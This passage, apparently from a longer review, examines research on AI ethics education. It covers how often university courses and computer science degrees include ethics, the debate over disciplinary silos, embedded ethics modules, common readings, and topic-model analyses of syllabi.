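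The studies also count ethics differently. Saltz and colleagues accepted any mention of a related topic, while Mittal and colleagues required substantive content, although one session was enough. The studies used different documents too. Judging by the data science courses, a study that relies on catalogue descriptions could miss about half of the courses with ethics in their syllabi. Correcting for this would raise the 12% by an unknown amount, because Saltz and colleagues had syllabi for some courses and only descriptions for others.

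The simplest way to detect a trend would be to repeat the 2019 count at the same 20 universities with the same rules. Although the existing studies used different rules, they all found visible ethics content in fewer than half of the courses. The three studies limited to AI or to computing as a whole found it in fewer than one in five.

All of these studies count courses, not students, so an introductory machine learning course with 600 students has the same weight as a seminar with 12. If large introductory courses include ethics more often than advanced ones, the share of students who encounter it would be higher than the share of courses that include it. Among the data science courses, though, Lyford and Mei found little difference in how often introductory and later courses include ethics.

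### Do computer science degrees require an ethics course?

Weichert and colleagues looked at degree requirements instead of individual technical courses, because a student whose machine learning course skips ethics may still have to study it elsewhere. Their sample of 250 universities consists of 148 from the top 200 in the QS world ranking for computer science and 102 other US universities in the top category for research activity. Of the 250, 145 were in the United States.

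The researchers counted only stand-alone courses mainly about the ethical, legal, policy or social implications of computing. They excluded general engineering ethics courses and ethics lessons within technical courses. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Ethics course in the degree | US public | US private | Outside the US | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required | 48 | 10 | 25 | 83 |
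| One way to meet a specific requirement | 6 | 6 | 2 | 14 |
| Elective | 15 | 9 | 13 | 37 |
| Not offered | 37 | 14 | 65 | 116 |
| Universities | 106 | 39 | 105 | 250 |

Overall, 33% of the degrees required an ethics course. In the US, 58 of 145 did (40%), with a higher share at public universities (45%) than at private ones (26%). Outside the US, 24% did, and 62% of universities offered no ethics course. Weichert and colleagues think shorter degrees and fewer electives explain much of the gap. They could include only universities with degree information in English, so their sample has few from Asia, Africa and South America.

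A smaller share of the higher-ranked universities offered a computing ethics course. Of the 26 US universities in the QS top 100, 14 (54%) offered none, compared with 5 of the 17 (29%) ranked between 100 and 200. Weichert and colleagues find this worrying, but with only 43 universities, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

An earlier study, *Ethics Education in Undergraduate Computer Science Programs in the United States* (Jung, Johnston and Noonan, 2023), examined 70 leading US programmes and found 30 courses devoted to ethics, 11 of which were required. So at least 40 of the programmes (57%) had no such course, close to the 14 of 26 (54%) in the later study.

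Jung and colleagues also found some ethics teaching in 59 of the 70 programmes (84%). This included 47 courses that covered ethics as one topic among others, only 7 of which were required. A programme can therefore count as teaching ethics even if most of its students graduate without studying any. One course is enough for a programme to count, which is how 84% of programmes can include ethics when only 12% of technical AI courses do.

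Top-ranked universities are a small part of US higher education. In *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, Barkhuff and Zegura (2026) took a random sample of 100 four-year US programmes, including some at small colleges left out of the rankings. Of these programmes, 55% required ethics, either as a separate course or as part of another. A sample of this size has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

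Accreditation was a major factor. ABET, the main US accrediting body for computing degrees, requires programmes to prepare students to make informed judgements that take ethical principles into account, but doesn't require a separate ethics course.

Dougherty compares the 55% with the 33% from Weichert and colleagues and notes that only the 55% includes ethics taught within other courses. The 33% also includes universities outside the United States, so the US figure of 40% is the better comparison. It reduces the gap from 22 percentage points to 15. Required ethics within technical courses probably explains part of the remaining gap, and the different mix of universities may explain the rest.

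These degree requirements don't have to involve AI. Johns Hopkins University met the standard with a required course called "The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Automation", and King Abdulaziz University in Saudi Arabia met it with "Professional Computing Issues". Weichert and colleagues didn't analyse the courses' content, so their 33% is an upper limit on the share of these degrees that require a stand-alone computing ethics course that covers any AI.

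## Do AI ethics courses shut out other disciplines?

In *You Can't Sit With Us*, Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei (2021) argue that AI ethics courses keep computer science apart from the humanities and social sciences, which leaves graduates less able to prevent harm. Much of their evidence comes from the crowdsourced list. They found very few courses that announced joint teaching, but this is weak evidence that teachers look down on each other's fields. A later study of a partly overlapping set of courses also found joint teaching far more often.

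### The ethical unicorn

Raji and colleagues use "exclusionary pedagogy" to mean teaching that reduces ethics to what computational methods can handle. Such teaching doesn't engage seriously with how other disciplines reach their conclusions, or admit what computational thinking misses. Suppose a class defines a fair hiring program as one that makes mistakes equally often for men and women, and has students adjust a model until it meets that definition. The students learn something useful, but the class fits the description if nobody mentions how a sociologist would study the employer or what the error rates leave out.

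"You Can't Sit With Us: Exclusionary Pedagogy in AI Ethics Education" argues that teaching AI ethics without serious engagement with other disciplines promotes the myth of the "ethical unicorn", a technologist who can build a system and also solve the social problems it causes. Unlike an older kind of expert, who claimed mastery of one technical field and might refuse responsibility for anything outside it, the ethical unicorn also claims social expertise, despite very little training in it.

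Raji and colleagues also doubt that engineers' morals are the main problem. Executives, salespeople and marketing staff make many of the decisions that lead to harm, sometimes without telling the engineers what a product is for. In research, funding arrangements and peer review let bad practices continue. They see most harm as a collective failure, and think preventing it requires people from law, business and other fields. A short ethics course could make things worse if it encourages engineers to see themselves as lone saviours.

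One of their examples is the 1907 collapse of the Quebec Bridge, which they first attribute to an engineer's miscalculations. Later they say that the engineers blamed by a Royal Commission were victims of confusing contracts, and that responsibility for most modern disasters lies somewhere between individuals and organisations. If so, training individuals would still prevent some harm, and the paper's claim that individual moral development can't address such incidents is too strong.

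### Who ran the 254 courses?

Raji and colleagues analysed 254 courses at 132 universities. They could read the full syllabus for only 84, although their introduction mentions "over 100" syllabi. Of the rest, 167 had no syllabus freely available online and 3 were not in English. The table combines some of the smaller departments.

| Home department | Courses | Share of 254 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 83 | 33% |
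| Information or library science | 54 | 21% |
| Philosophy | 31 | 12% |
| Engineering and mathematics | 28 | 11% |
| Communications and media studies | 28 | 11% |
| Law and business | 15 | 6% |
| Science, technology and society | 5 | 2% |
| Other | 6 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 4 | 2% |

Technical departments ran about 44% of the courses, and departments in the humanities, social sciences and professions ran about 52%, so other disciplines were teaching the subject too. The complaint is that the two groups of departments taught it separately.

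However, the paper overstates the role of computer science. It claims that computer scientists teach most of these courses to other computer scientists, citing the 2020 tech ethics study by Fiesler's group. But in that study, computer science departments ran only a third of the courses, as the table above shows, and philosophers outnumbered computer scientists among the instructors.

A course's department isn't always a good guide to its teacher's field either. The crowdsourced list now includes a required ethics course in Lakehead University's computer science department, taught by instructors with doctorates in the humanities. Information schools are also hard to classify, since many of them combine computing with social science. Raji and colleagues grouped the 54 information school courses with the humanities and social sciences. Counting them as interdisciplinary would have raised that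 category from under 2% of all courses to 23%.

Many of the courses were probably not about AI. The researchers call all 254 "AI ethics courses", but they seem to have kept nearly everything on the crowdsourced list, including courses on video games and information policy. By contrast, Garrett and colleagues found only 31 stand-alone AI ethics courses in the United States. A course on the ethics of video games may not need to discuss the limits of machine learning.

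### Three mechanisms of exclusion

Raji and colleagues describe three ways in which the disciplines exclude each other.

They call one "methodological dogmatism", meaning that each side dismisses the other's way of reaching conclusions. Some humanities and social science courses taught that numerical fixes are inadequate for certain harms because they leave out too much of the real situation. Several computer science courses analysed ethical problems only with computational or engineering methods, and a few consisted mainly of technical projects or problem sets, with no readings or scheduled discussions. Only one course explicitly mentioned that disciplines differ in their methods, and only that course taught humanities or social science methods as a supplement to computational thinking. No course explicitly included discussion of its own discipline's limits.

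A lack of joint work between fields, such as papers or projects, also shuts out other disciplines. The researchers trace this to courses that teach students from one field in that field's vocabulary. Philosophers assume that students know the main ethical theories, while computer scientists rarely explain their equations to outsiders. Of the 254 courses, 5 allowed teaching across disciplines or had prerequisites loose enough for students from various majors to enrol together. Four had an explicitly interdisciplinary host, often a university institute. The University of California, Berkeley ran separate courses in its law school, information school, computer science department and history department.

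Thirty-five courses were compulsory, mostly for computer science students. Raji and colleagues suggest that departments have little reason to open such courses to students from other departments, because their own students have to take them.

The remaining mechanism, siloed citations, is the tendency of courses to assign authors from their own side of the divide.

### How strong is the evidence?

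Omissions from a syllabus are especially weak evidence here. Syllabi in any subject rarely mention discussing the weaknesses of the instructor's own field, so finding no such mention in 84 syllabi is not very surprising. For the other 170 courses, the researchers had at most a catalogue entry or similar details, which might list prerequisites or a second department but would be unlikely to discuss method.

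There is also no comparison group. Most university courses have one teacher from one department, whatever the subject. To show that AI ethics is unusually closed, the researchers would need to know how often other interdisciplinary courses, such as environmental policy, are open to students from all the fields they draw on. Even a very low figure for AI ethics could just reflect how universities assign and fund teaching.

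The coding is hard to check. The paper links to a spreadsheet with details of the analysis, but it reports no codebook or measure of agreement, and Raji did the empirical analysis alone. Small differences in the coding rules would matter a lot because the main results are counts of one, four and five. For example, an early version of the crowdsourced list already had at least six courses that named two or more departments or were cross-listed. One was Columbia University's "Data: past, present, and future", which came from history and applied mathematics and had no prerequisites.

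Raji and colleagues classed 4 of 254 courses (under 2%) as interdisciplinary. Javed and colleagues, who drew largely on the same list, later classed 28 of 166 (17%) as multidisciplinary. They used a looser rule, counting any course that at least two departments taught together, while Raji and colleagues required an explicitly interdisciplinary host. The later study also covered a wider geographical range, but that can't explain the whole gap, because 16 of its 116 North American courses (14%) qualified. In Europe, 12 of 33 (36%) did.

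Even by that count, a single instructor or department ran most courses, and Javed and colleagues agree that universities teach AI ethics in silos. They also criticise earlier studies, including this one, for relying on subjective human coding and mostly Western courses.

*A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* provides some newer support for the claim that courses treat ethics as a technical problem. In its sample, the fairness material in syllabi from predominantly white US institutions mostly covered common definitions, measures and ways to reduce unequal treatment. Only four of these institutions mentioned justice, and they focused on legal implications. The sample was small, but this is closer to direct evidence of narrow teaching than a missing sentence about method is.

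### The argument from the history of computing

Raji and colleagues base their case on both syllabi and decades of research into how computer science teaches students what counts as serious work. One analysis of degree requirements at 31 US universities found that usability, the most human-centred specialisation, was also the least offered. The anthropologist Diana Forsythe studied AI developers at work and found that they valued technical skill, neglected users' needs and belittled work they associated with women. Raji and colleagues admit that some of this research predates the recent push for ethics teaching.

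It then discusses how academics classify disciplines. In 1973 Anthony Biglan published a study of how 168 university teachers viewed 36 subjects, and sorted the subjects as "hard" or "soft" and "pure" or "applied". Computer science counts as hard and applied, and the humanities as soft and pure. Raji and colleagues hypothesize that these labels are really judgements of economic worth, which make it seem natural for computer scientists to lead. That is plausible, but the classification isn't evidence of what happens in an ethics class.

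They concede that the humanities and social sciences share the blame, and quote danah boyd, a social scientist at Microsoft, who called academic disciplines "brutally myopic". They still focus on computer science because its products affect so many people.

*Atomist or Holist?* (2022) raises the opposite concern and asks whether people from the humanities and softer social sciences who take part in ethics reviews of AI have the technical knowledge to judge it accurately. They may blame a feature of the technology for something that results from how an organisation uses it. The paper proposes accrediting reviewers, perhaps after an internship in industry or in a computer science department. It is about reviewers, but the same worry applies to a philosopher who teaches a class on machine learning.

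Later evidence on attitudes is mixed. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Darling-Wolf and Patitsas in which computer science undergraduates believed that neither their training nor the job market rewards ethics. An essay in *Technology Ethics in Action* says that computer scientists who have taught themselves some ethics often teach these classes, because universities undervalue deeper expertise. But the preference for interdisciplinary teams in Barkhuff and colleagues' survey suggests that many computing educators value other fields, at least in principle. *AI ethics education*, a systematic literature review, also found that efforts to teach the subject draw on a holistic view.

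*What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner* (2022) discusses the ethical unicorn argument and examines whether people who work on responsible AI come from computer science. If many don't, adding ethics to technical degrees won't reach much of the workforce.

### What would a more open course look like?

Raji and colleagues make five recommendations:

- Show students successful work by people from different fields, and have them collaborate across departments, ideally through joint courses with few prerequisites.
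- Start from real problems and ask what skills they need, instead of starting from the skills that the students already have.
- Discuss everyone with a stake in a system, including regulators and the people it affects.
- Bring in affected people and community organisers as speakers.
- Teach students to judge when a discipline's methods suit a problem and what those methods miss.

One suggested model for mixed methods is a climate study in northern Sweden that combined temperature and rainfall records with interviews of Sami reindeer herders.

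Some of the paper's advice has better support than the rest. It recommends frequent case studies, but *Conveying the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in K–12 and Academia*, by Tschoppe, Katsarov and colleagues, cites a 2022 meta-analysis which found that learning through experience works better than classic case discussions. Shared projects and work with affected groups would fit that finding better than more discussion of well-known scandals. The advice to consider everyone with a stake also appears in computing education. For *Designing Stakeholder-Based Pedagogy for AI Ethics Education*, Zhang, Suresh and Netter interviewed 14 instructors about courses in which students consider how AI affects different groups.

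A practical objection is that technical students may not take such a course seriously. *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency* (2021) describes a compulsory course for master's students in AI at the University of Amsterdam. Its instructors cite the exclusion paper among earlier surveys of courses, yet the course and all its teachers belong to the university's Informatics Institute. The instructors consider law, privacy, philosophy and justice important, but they didn't want students to see the course as a distraction from their real work. Students may well engage more with a course like this, but they may also conclude that ethics matters only when it resembles computer science.

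### Does joint teaching work?

Several universities have tried full courses with teachers from different fields. MIT's *Bridging philosophy and AI to explore computing ethics* describes a course led by a philosopher, Skow, and a computer scientist, Solar-Lezama. Graduate students from the two fields run a weekly discussion class. Skow says the course isn't meant to guarantee that new programmers always do the right thing. At Baldwin Wallace University, professors of psychology, philosophy and computer science taught 20 students in a course open to any major. William & Mary's *Where AI meets ethics* (2026) announced a minor that combines courses from computer science and philosophy.

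These accounts come from the universities' own publicity and give no measured results. *Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Life 2.0* (2024) provides slightly more evidence. Its instructors taught AI to students from different majors and reported that law and computer science students enriched each other's discussions. The students said they could explain how common AI applications work and think about the ethical issues, but nobody compared them with students in a single-subject class.

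Researchers have better evidence on short lessons, or modules, inside technical courses. Raji and colleagues dismiss ethics modules developed "for and within computer science" as quick fixes, but that criticism applies less to Harvard's programme, where philosophers help write the modules. Its founders explain in *Embedded EthiCS* (2018) that they had noticed how easily computer scientists forget ethics when concentrating on a technical problem, so they wanted students to practise ethical thinking repeatedly instead of taking one separate course.

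In autumn 2021, two Northeastern University instructors with joint appointments in philosophy and computer science taught values analysis modules in seven sections of five computing courses. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education*, by Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, describes two of the modules. In the AI course, students discussed what a self-driving car should do when every option endangers someone, then worked out whose interests such cars affect and where those interests conflict. In the machine learning course, they compared philosophical accounts of fairness with computer scientists' formal criteria, and considered whether there are ethical reasons to reject even a perfectly accurate prediction program. This is close to the discussion of a discipline's limits that Raji and colleagues couldn't find in any syllabus.

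The modules took no more than two class periods, in courses that began with 462 students. Kopec and colleagues registered their study plan in advance and found that the modules had a positive effect on the moral attitudes they wanted to encourage, such as recognising that designers share responsibility for how people use a product. Students also felt more motivated and better prepared to deal with ethical questions at work. The programme used only the equivalent of one course from the two instructors' teaching load each semester. Kopec recommends modules partly for their speed. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that Harvard has helped nine Hispanic-serving institutions pilot ethics programmes focused on AI.

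The University of Toronto's *Publications and Presentations* page summarises three similar studies. In 2022, researchers found that two modules in a programming course significantly increased students' interest in ethics and their confidence in raising ethical issues. A 2023 study suggested that a few modules spread over a degree may be enough, and that adding more doesn't necessarily help.

These results don't settle the dispute, because the studies mostly measured attitudes and confidence. Raji and colleagues worry that computer scientists already overestimate their grasp of social problems. A student who feels ready to handle ethical questions after two classes could be better prepared or on the way to becoming an ethical unicorn. A more useful test would give students a realistic problem and check whether they recognise when they need a lawyer, a social scientist or the people affected.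 The closest evidence is Toronto's 2024 study of students on work and research placements, which suggested that earlier modules helped some of them recognise and deal with ethical issues there.

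## Which books, articles and films are assigned?

AI ethics courses have no standard textbook. In a 2025 sample of 24 courses, the most common main text appeared in only four. Many courses assign news stories about well-known failures. Raji and colleagues argue that computer science courses assign different authors from humanities and social science courses, but their evidence is weak.

### News stories

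Garrett and colleagues found that most of the stand-alone AI ethics courses with a reading list assigned news articles, although they don't say how many of the 31 courses had a list. Three stories were common in classes on bias:

- In 2015, Google Photos labelled two Black people as gorillas.
- In 2016, the US news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime.
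- In 2017, *The New York Times* reported on Stanford researchers who had tried to predict people's sexuality from photographs of their faces.

COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, works well as a case in both technical and non-technical courses. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the software had rated Black people as high-risk more often than white people. Its developer replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Researchers later proved that an imperfect score generally can't meet both standards of fairness if the groups' recorded reoffending rates differ. A machine learning class can work through the proof, and a law class can debate which standard a court should prefer.

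Many of the other articles criticised Facebook. They covered fake news, the manipulation of news feeds, and the harvesting of users' profiles by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. One was about the "people you may know" feature, which had suggested that a mental health practitioner's patients connect with each other. Garrett and colleagues think Facebook was a useful example because students might use it themselves and so understand the consequences directly.

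Instructors also assigned articles on employers who monitor their staff, an algorithm that helps social workers decide when to involve child protective services, and whether robots should have rights. The articles Garrett and colleagues cite as examples date from 2012 to 2018, so current courses have probably replaced many of them.

### Fiction and film

Raji and colleagues name two items that were popular across all kinds of courses. One is "Machine Bias", ProPublica's main article on COMPAS. The other is "Humans Need Not Apply", a short film by the YouTuber CGP Grey about machines taking over human work.

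The *Course Reader* for a UC Davis computer science course on ethics lists two feature-length dramas about nuclear war, *Testament* (1983) and *Threads* (1984). It also includes Aldo Leopold's 1949 essay "The Land Ethic" and an article by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on preventing existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future.

At the same university, Rogaway's *ECS 189* (2024) centred on the television series *Black Mirror*, whose episodes imagine how technology could go wrong. The course had no required text. Students led classes on particular episodes, and those who chose a creative project pitched their own episode in groups of two or three. None of the syllabus studies gives a count for films or fiction, so it's hard to say how unusual these two courses are.

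### Do computer scientists and humanities scholars assign different authors?

Raji and colleagues report that humanities and social science courses rarely assigned textbooks or articles by authors with a computer science background. They take this to mean that one field's findings either don't count as evidence in another or are too technical for its students to follow.

They support the claim with two lists of commonly assigned books. The computer science list includes Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

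| Common in | Book | Author | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities and social sciences | *Algorithms of Oppression* | Safiya Umoja Noble | Racism in search engine results |
| Humanities and social sciences | *Automating Inequality* | Virginia Eubanks | Automated decisions about poor people |
| Humanities and social sciences | *Digital Community, Digital Citizen* | Jason Ohler | Digital citizenship and schools |
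| Humanities and social sciences | *Digital Media Ethics* | Charles Ess | Ethical questions about digital media |
| Computer science | *Ethics for the Information Age* | Michael J. Quinn | Computing ethics textbook |
| Computer science | *A Gift of Fire* | Sara Baase and Timothy M. Henry | Computing ethics textbook |
| Computer science | *Superintelligence* | Bostrom | Machines that surpass human intelligence |

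According to Raji and colleagues, the humanities and social science readings mostly look at the people who make decisions about algorithms and the people those decisions affect. The computer science readings usually treat the same problems as matters of engineering responsibility or of controlling a system with unintended effects.

The biggest weakness is that the paper gives no counts for any of these books. If computer science departments taught the same share of the 84 courses with full syllabi as they did of the whole sample, about 27 of those syllabi came from them, and a book could be "frequently referenced" if it appeared in four or five of them.

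To test the claim, we would need to know how often each group of courses assigned authors from the other side. A list of each side's favourites wouldn't show that overlap, even with counts. If Quinn's textbook appeared in ten computer science courses and Noble's book in eight, Quinn would rank higher, but many computer science students would still read Noble.

Bostrom also doesn't clearly fit Raji and colleagues' statement that all the authors on the computer science list have a background or academic affiliation in computer science. When *Superintelligence* came out, he was a professor in Oxford's philosophy faculty. He has a master's degree in computational neuroscience, which may be why they put him on that list. If we count him as a philosopher, one of the three books they chose to represent computer science courses comes from the humanities.

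They judge some other authors by the style of the book instead. They say that two popular books, *Weapons of Math Destruction* by Cathy O'Neil and *The Second Machine Age*, are not by computer scientists but still favour an analytical or economic interpretation. This makes the claim hard to disprove, because a computer science course that assigns a book by someone outside the field can still count as narrow if the book is analytical enough.

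O'Neil is hard to place on either side. The Scholarly Kitchen's *"Weapons of Math Destruction," by Cathy O'Neil* (2016) describes her as a mathematician and data scientist with a Harvard doctorate who taught at Barnard College and then worked at a hedge fund. But her book, like Noble's and Eubanks's work, is about the damage that algorithms do to society.

A simpler explanation for much of the difference between the lists is that the courses cover different subjects, so their reading lists would differ even if the instructors respected each other's fields. The books by Quinn and by Baase and Henry are textbooks for computing students, so a media studies course would have little reason to use them. Ohler's and Ess's books are about digital life in general, and many of the 254 courses were probably not about AI either.

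Some current courses mix the two kinds of reading. The University of Washington's *Computer Ethics*, a computer science course taught in early 2026, required the first chapter of *Artificial Unintelligence* by the data journalist Meredith Broussard. Its optional reading included a paper on why AT&T took so long to automate the work of telephone operators. According to its description, the course also offers critical perspectives from science and technology studies.

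Another course, *Algorithms and Social Justice*, teaches students to use Jupyter notebooks (documents that combine text with working code) and covers statistical measures of fairness. Its main books include those by Noble, Eubanks and O'Neil. These two examples show that instructors can combine technical work with social criticism without much difficulty, though two courses are too few to show what is typical.

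The claim may still be partly right. None of the four books on the humanities and social science list is by a computer scientist, and probably few philosophy or media courses assign technical papers on machine learning. The evidence that computer science courses ignore work from other fields is much weaker.

### Is there a shared canon?

The 2025 study *A Justice Lens on Fairness and Ethics Courses in Computing Education* gives counts for the most common main texts in its 24 syllabi.

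| Main text | Courses | Share of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| *Weapons of Math Destruction*, Cathy O'Neil | 4 | 17% |
| *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan | 3 | 13% |
| *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Kush Varshney | 2 | 8% |

At most 9 of the 24 courses used these books, or fewer if any course used more than one. At least 15 courses therefore had another main text or none.

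O'Neil's book is the only one of the three that Raji and colleagues also named as popular. She had published an op-ed in 2017 accusing academics of neglecting the subject, just before Fiesler started the crowdsourced list. The other two books explain technical methods in detail, and they are probably popular partly because the sample favoured graduate courses on fairness.

*Fairness and Machine Learning* is also a textbook by authors from different disciplines, a kind that Raji and colleagues had trouble finding. Barocas has a doctorate in media, culture and communication, and Hardt and Narayanan are computer scientists.

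The counts include only main texts. The researchers found more authors from marginalised backgrounds among the weekly and supplementary readings, so a book such as *Algorithms of Oppression* could be quite common without appearing in the table. An instructor who assigns one chapter of it wouldn't list it as the main text.

Mittal and colleagues examined 75 courses in India and found that at most seven listed any reading specifically on AI ethics. Most of the 75 courses listed standard technical textbooks, such as *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig and *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* by Christopher Bishop.

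A technical textbook can still include some ethics. The edition of Russell and Norvig's book that the researchers cite has a section on the ethics and risks of developing AI. Students may have read that section for their one session on ethics, but we can't tell from a syllabus that lists only the book's title.

The few ethics titles in the Indian syllabi were different from the American ones:

- *AI Ethics* by Mark Coeckelbergh
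- *Responsible Artificial Intelligence* by Virginia Dignum
- *Towards a Code of Ethics for Artificial Intelligence* by Paula Boddington
- *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*
- *AI for Social Impact*, an online book

Mittal and colleagues think instructors lack widely used materials partly because nobody has settled what every student should know about AI ethics. They compare AI ethics with accessibility, which computing courses also neglected until educators produced dedicated textbooks with examples and assessments.

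The studies provide little evidence of a shared canon of books. Courses seem to have more examples in common than texts. COMPAS, for instance, appears among the common material in the studies by Garrett and colleagues and by Raji and colleagues. But both teams took courses from the crowdsourced list, so some of the same syllabi probably contributed to both results.

Courses can also discuss the same example without assigning the same reading. One instructor can assign "Machine Bias", another ProPublica's longer explanation of its methods, and a third a later mathematical paper on fairness. All three classes would discuss COMPAS, but a count of titles would show no overlap.

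### What would Open Syllabus counts add?

Open Syllabus, a much larger database, could give better counts. Its *about os* page describes a non-profit collection of 21 million English-language syllabi from 140 countries, mostly gathered from public university websites. The free search tool covers most of the data but not the most recent, which requires a subscription or a trial account, so current counts for books such as *Weapons of Math Destruction* are not fully open to the public.

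The counts measure how many syllabi mention a title, so a book that appears ten times in one syllabus counts once. Suggested reading has the same weight as required reading. The database has no enrolment figures, so a small seminar counts as much as an online course with thousands of students. Each title also gets a score from 1 to 100 based on its rank, and the top 28 titles all score 100.

The main problem for AI ethics is that these totals cover every subject. *Algorithms of Oppression* might appear in courses on sociology, librarianship or media studies that have nothing else to do with AI. EdScoop's *Database of 7 million syllabi pulls back the curtain on higher ed* reports that some news outlets mistakenly attributed Karl Marx's high count to left-leaning economics courses, when he was mostly on history and politics syllabi. Open Syllabus now sorts courses into 62 fields, which would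 help, but a field as broad as computer science still combines ethics courses with programming courses.

The counts are also a poor guide to trends unless we adjust for the size of the collection. It had about 6 million syllabi in 2019 and has 21 million now, so a book's count would have more than tripled even if instructors had kept assigning it at the same rate.

New books are also at a disadvantage because they seem to take a long time to reach many syllabi. EdSurge's *Diving Deeper Into What 6 Million Syllabi Say About Higher Education* (2019) noted that most of the popular authors in the database were long dead or retired. Individual instructors can be much faster. HuMetricsHSS's *Valuing the Syllabus as Scholarship* quotes Mark Sample, a digital studies scholar, who got *Algorithms of Oppression* the day after it came out and put it on his syllabus for the following Monday.

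News stories and films are harder to count. Open Syllabus finds titles by matching them against library and research catalogues, which probably omit many news articles. It also misses films when a syllabus gives the title and date but not the director. For example, it probably wouldn't count "Humans Need Not Apply" if the instructor didn't name CGP Grey.

The database could be more useful for testing the claim about separate reading lists. One of its tools maps the million most common titles by how often they appear on the same syllabus. If Quinn's textbook rarely appeared with Noble's or Eubanks's books, even in computer science ethics courses, Raji and colleagues would have much stronger evidence.

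## What do computers find when they read the syllabi?

Computer analysis has so far added little to what hand coding found about AI ethics courses. In the best-known study, Javed and colleagues found five broad subjects in 166 syllabi and reported that the emphasis varied by department. They used this to propose a model of three separate kinds of teaching, but their data only partly support it. Language models can now sort thousands of course documents in days, which makes much larger studies feasible, but people need to check the results carefully.

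### How does a topic model work?

Javed and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a common kind of topic model. The program works only from how often each word appears in each document, without a list of subjects to look for.

LDA treats a topic as a set of probabilities, one for each word in the collection, and a document as a mixture of topics. Suppose a collection has only four words and two topics:

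| Word | Topic A | Topic B |
|---|---|---|
| privacy | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| law | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| robot | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| moral | 0.1 | 0.4 |

If a syllabus is 75% topic A and 25% topic B, the chance that any given word is "privacy" is 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.325. For "robot" it is 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.175. In a syllabus of 200 words, we would expect "privacy" to appear about 65 times and "robot" about 35 times.

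A real analysis has to work backwards from the word counts to the topics and mixtures, which are hidden ("latent"). The Dirichlet distribution in the name describes which mixtures are likely before the program has any data. One common method starts by assigning every word in every syllabus to a topic at random. The program then goes through the words one at a time and reassigns each of them, using two numbers for each topic:

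- how many of the other words in the same syllabus currently belong to the topic
- how large a share of the topic this particular word makes up across the whole collection

For example, take one use of "law" in a syllabus where six of the other words currently belong to topic A and two to topic B. If "law" makes up 40% of topic A and 10% of topic B, the weight is 6 × 0.4 = 2.4 for topic A and 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 for topic B. If we ignore some small constants, the program puts this use of "law" in topic A with probability 2.4/2.6, or about 92%. After many passes through the collection, words that often occur in the same syllabi tend to end up in the same topic.

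Researchers have to choose the number of topics, usually by trying several numbers and comparing coherence scores, which measure how often a topic's most probable words occur in the same documents. Javed and colleagues used u_mass, a score that compares words in pairs. If 40 syllabi contain "law" and 30 of those also contain "privacy", the pair's score is the natural logarithm of 30/40, about −0.29. If only 3 of the 40 also contain "robot", the score for "law" and "robot" is about −2.59. Scores closer to zero mean a more coherent topic. The paper doesn't report the scores, so readers can't tell whether ten topics was clearly the best choice or only slightly better than eight.

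LDA produces only lists of words, so two experts named each topic based on its 15 most probable words, its closeness to other topics, and the syllabi where it was common. Javed and colleagues criticised earlier studies for relying on subjective human coding, but their own method moves much of that subjectivity to the naming stage, as they partly acknowledge.

Cline, Ball and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Analysis for Philosophical Education*, used LDA to analyse 184 readings from two AI ethics courses that they teach. The courses cover 17 subjects, and the researchers set the program to find six topics. They could make sense of the topics, which included "privacy and risk" and "design, responsibility", but the topics didn't match the 17 subjects. Some mismatch was inevitable with only six topics. LDA can pick out broad themes, but it may merge subjects that an instructor would teach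 in separate weeks.

### Ten topics in 166 syllabi

The 166 syllabi came from 105 universities, and more than half (94) were for undergraduate courses only. Before running the model, Javed and colleagues removed common words such as "the" and reduced the rest to their basic forms.

Five of the ten topics were administrative, with words such as "grade", "email" and "plagiarism". Syllabi contain a lot of this material. In syllabi where responsibility was the main topic, for example, the five subject topics made up about 67% of the content, which apparently leaves a third for administration. The researchers set the administrative topics aside and rescaled the others.

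| Topic | Some of its most probable words |
|---|---|
| Media and society | society, digital, internet, algorithm, culture, platform |
| Philosophy | philosophy, human, moral, machine, future, robot |
| Responsibility | decision, people, principle, responsibility, law, explain |
| Data security | data, legal, law, security, algorithm, bias |
| Applications | AI, application, video, search, develop, support |

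Ethics was not one of the topics. LDA identifies topics by words that distinguish some documents from others, and the word "ethics" appears in nearly every ethics syllabus.

Bias didn't get its own topic either, although Garrett and colleagues, coding by hand, found it in 87% of stand-alone AI ethics courses. In the topic model, "bias" appears only as a word in the data security topic. The same explanation may apply, since a subject that most courses cover does little to tell them apart. Anyone using the five topics to judge what students learn would miss the subject that hand coders found most often.

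Hand coders had no category like "applications", which covers projects and the technical side of building AI systems. Javed and colleagues think the category appeared because they had added courses from outside the United States.

The next table shows how much of the subject content each topic made up in each type of department.

| Department | Courses | Media and society | Philosophy | Responsibility | Data security | Applications |
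|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 71 | 16% | 19% | 23% | 21% | 21% |
| Humanities | 62 | 31% | 18% | 20% | 13% | 18% |
| Law | 5 | 9% | 17% | 15% | 45% | 15% |
| Multidisciplinary | 28 | 17% | 31% | 14% | 15% | 22% |

An even split would give each topic 20%, so the computer science courses were fairly balanced. The most striking figure is the 45% for data security in law courses, but it comes from five syllabi, all from North America. How to interpret it also depends on the topic's name. "Legal" and "law" are among the most probable words in data security, so the experts could reasonably have called it "data and the law", and a high share in law courses would then be unsurprising.

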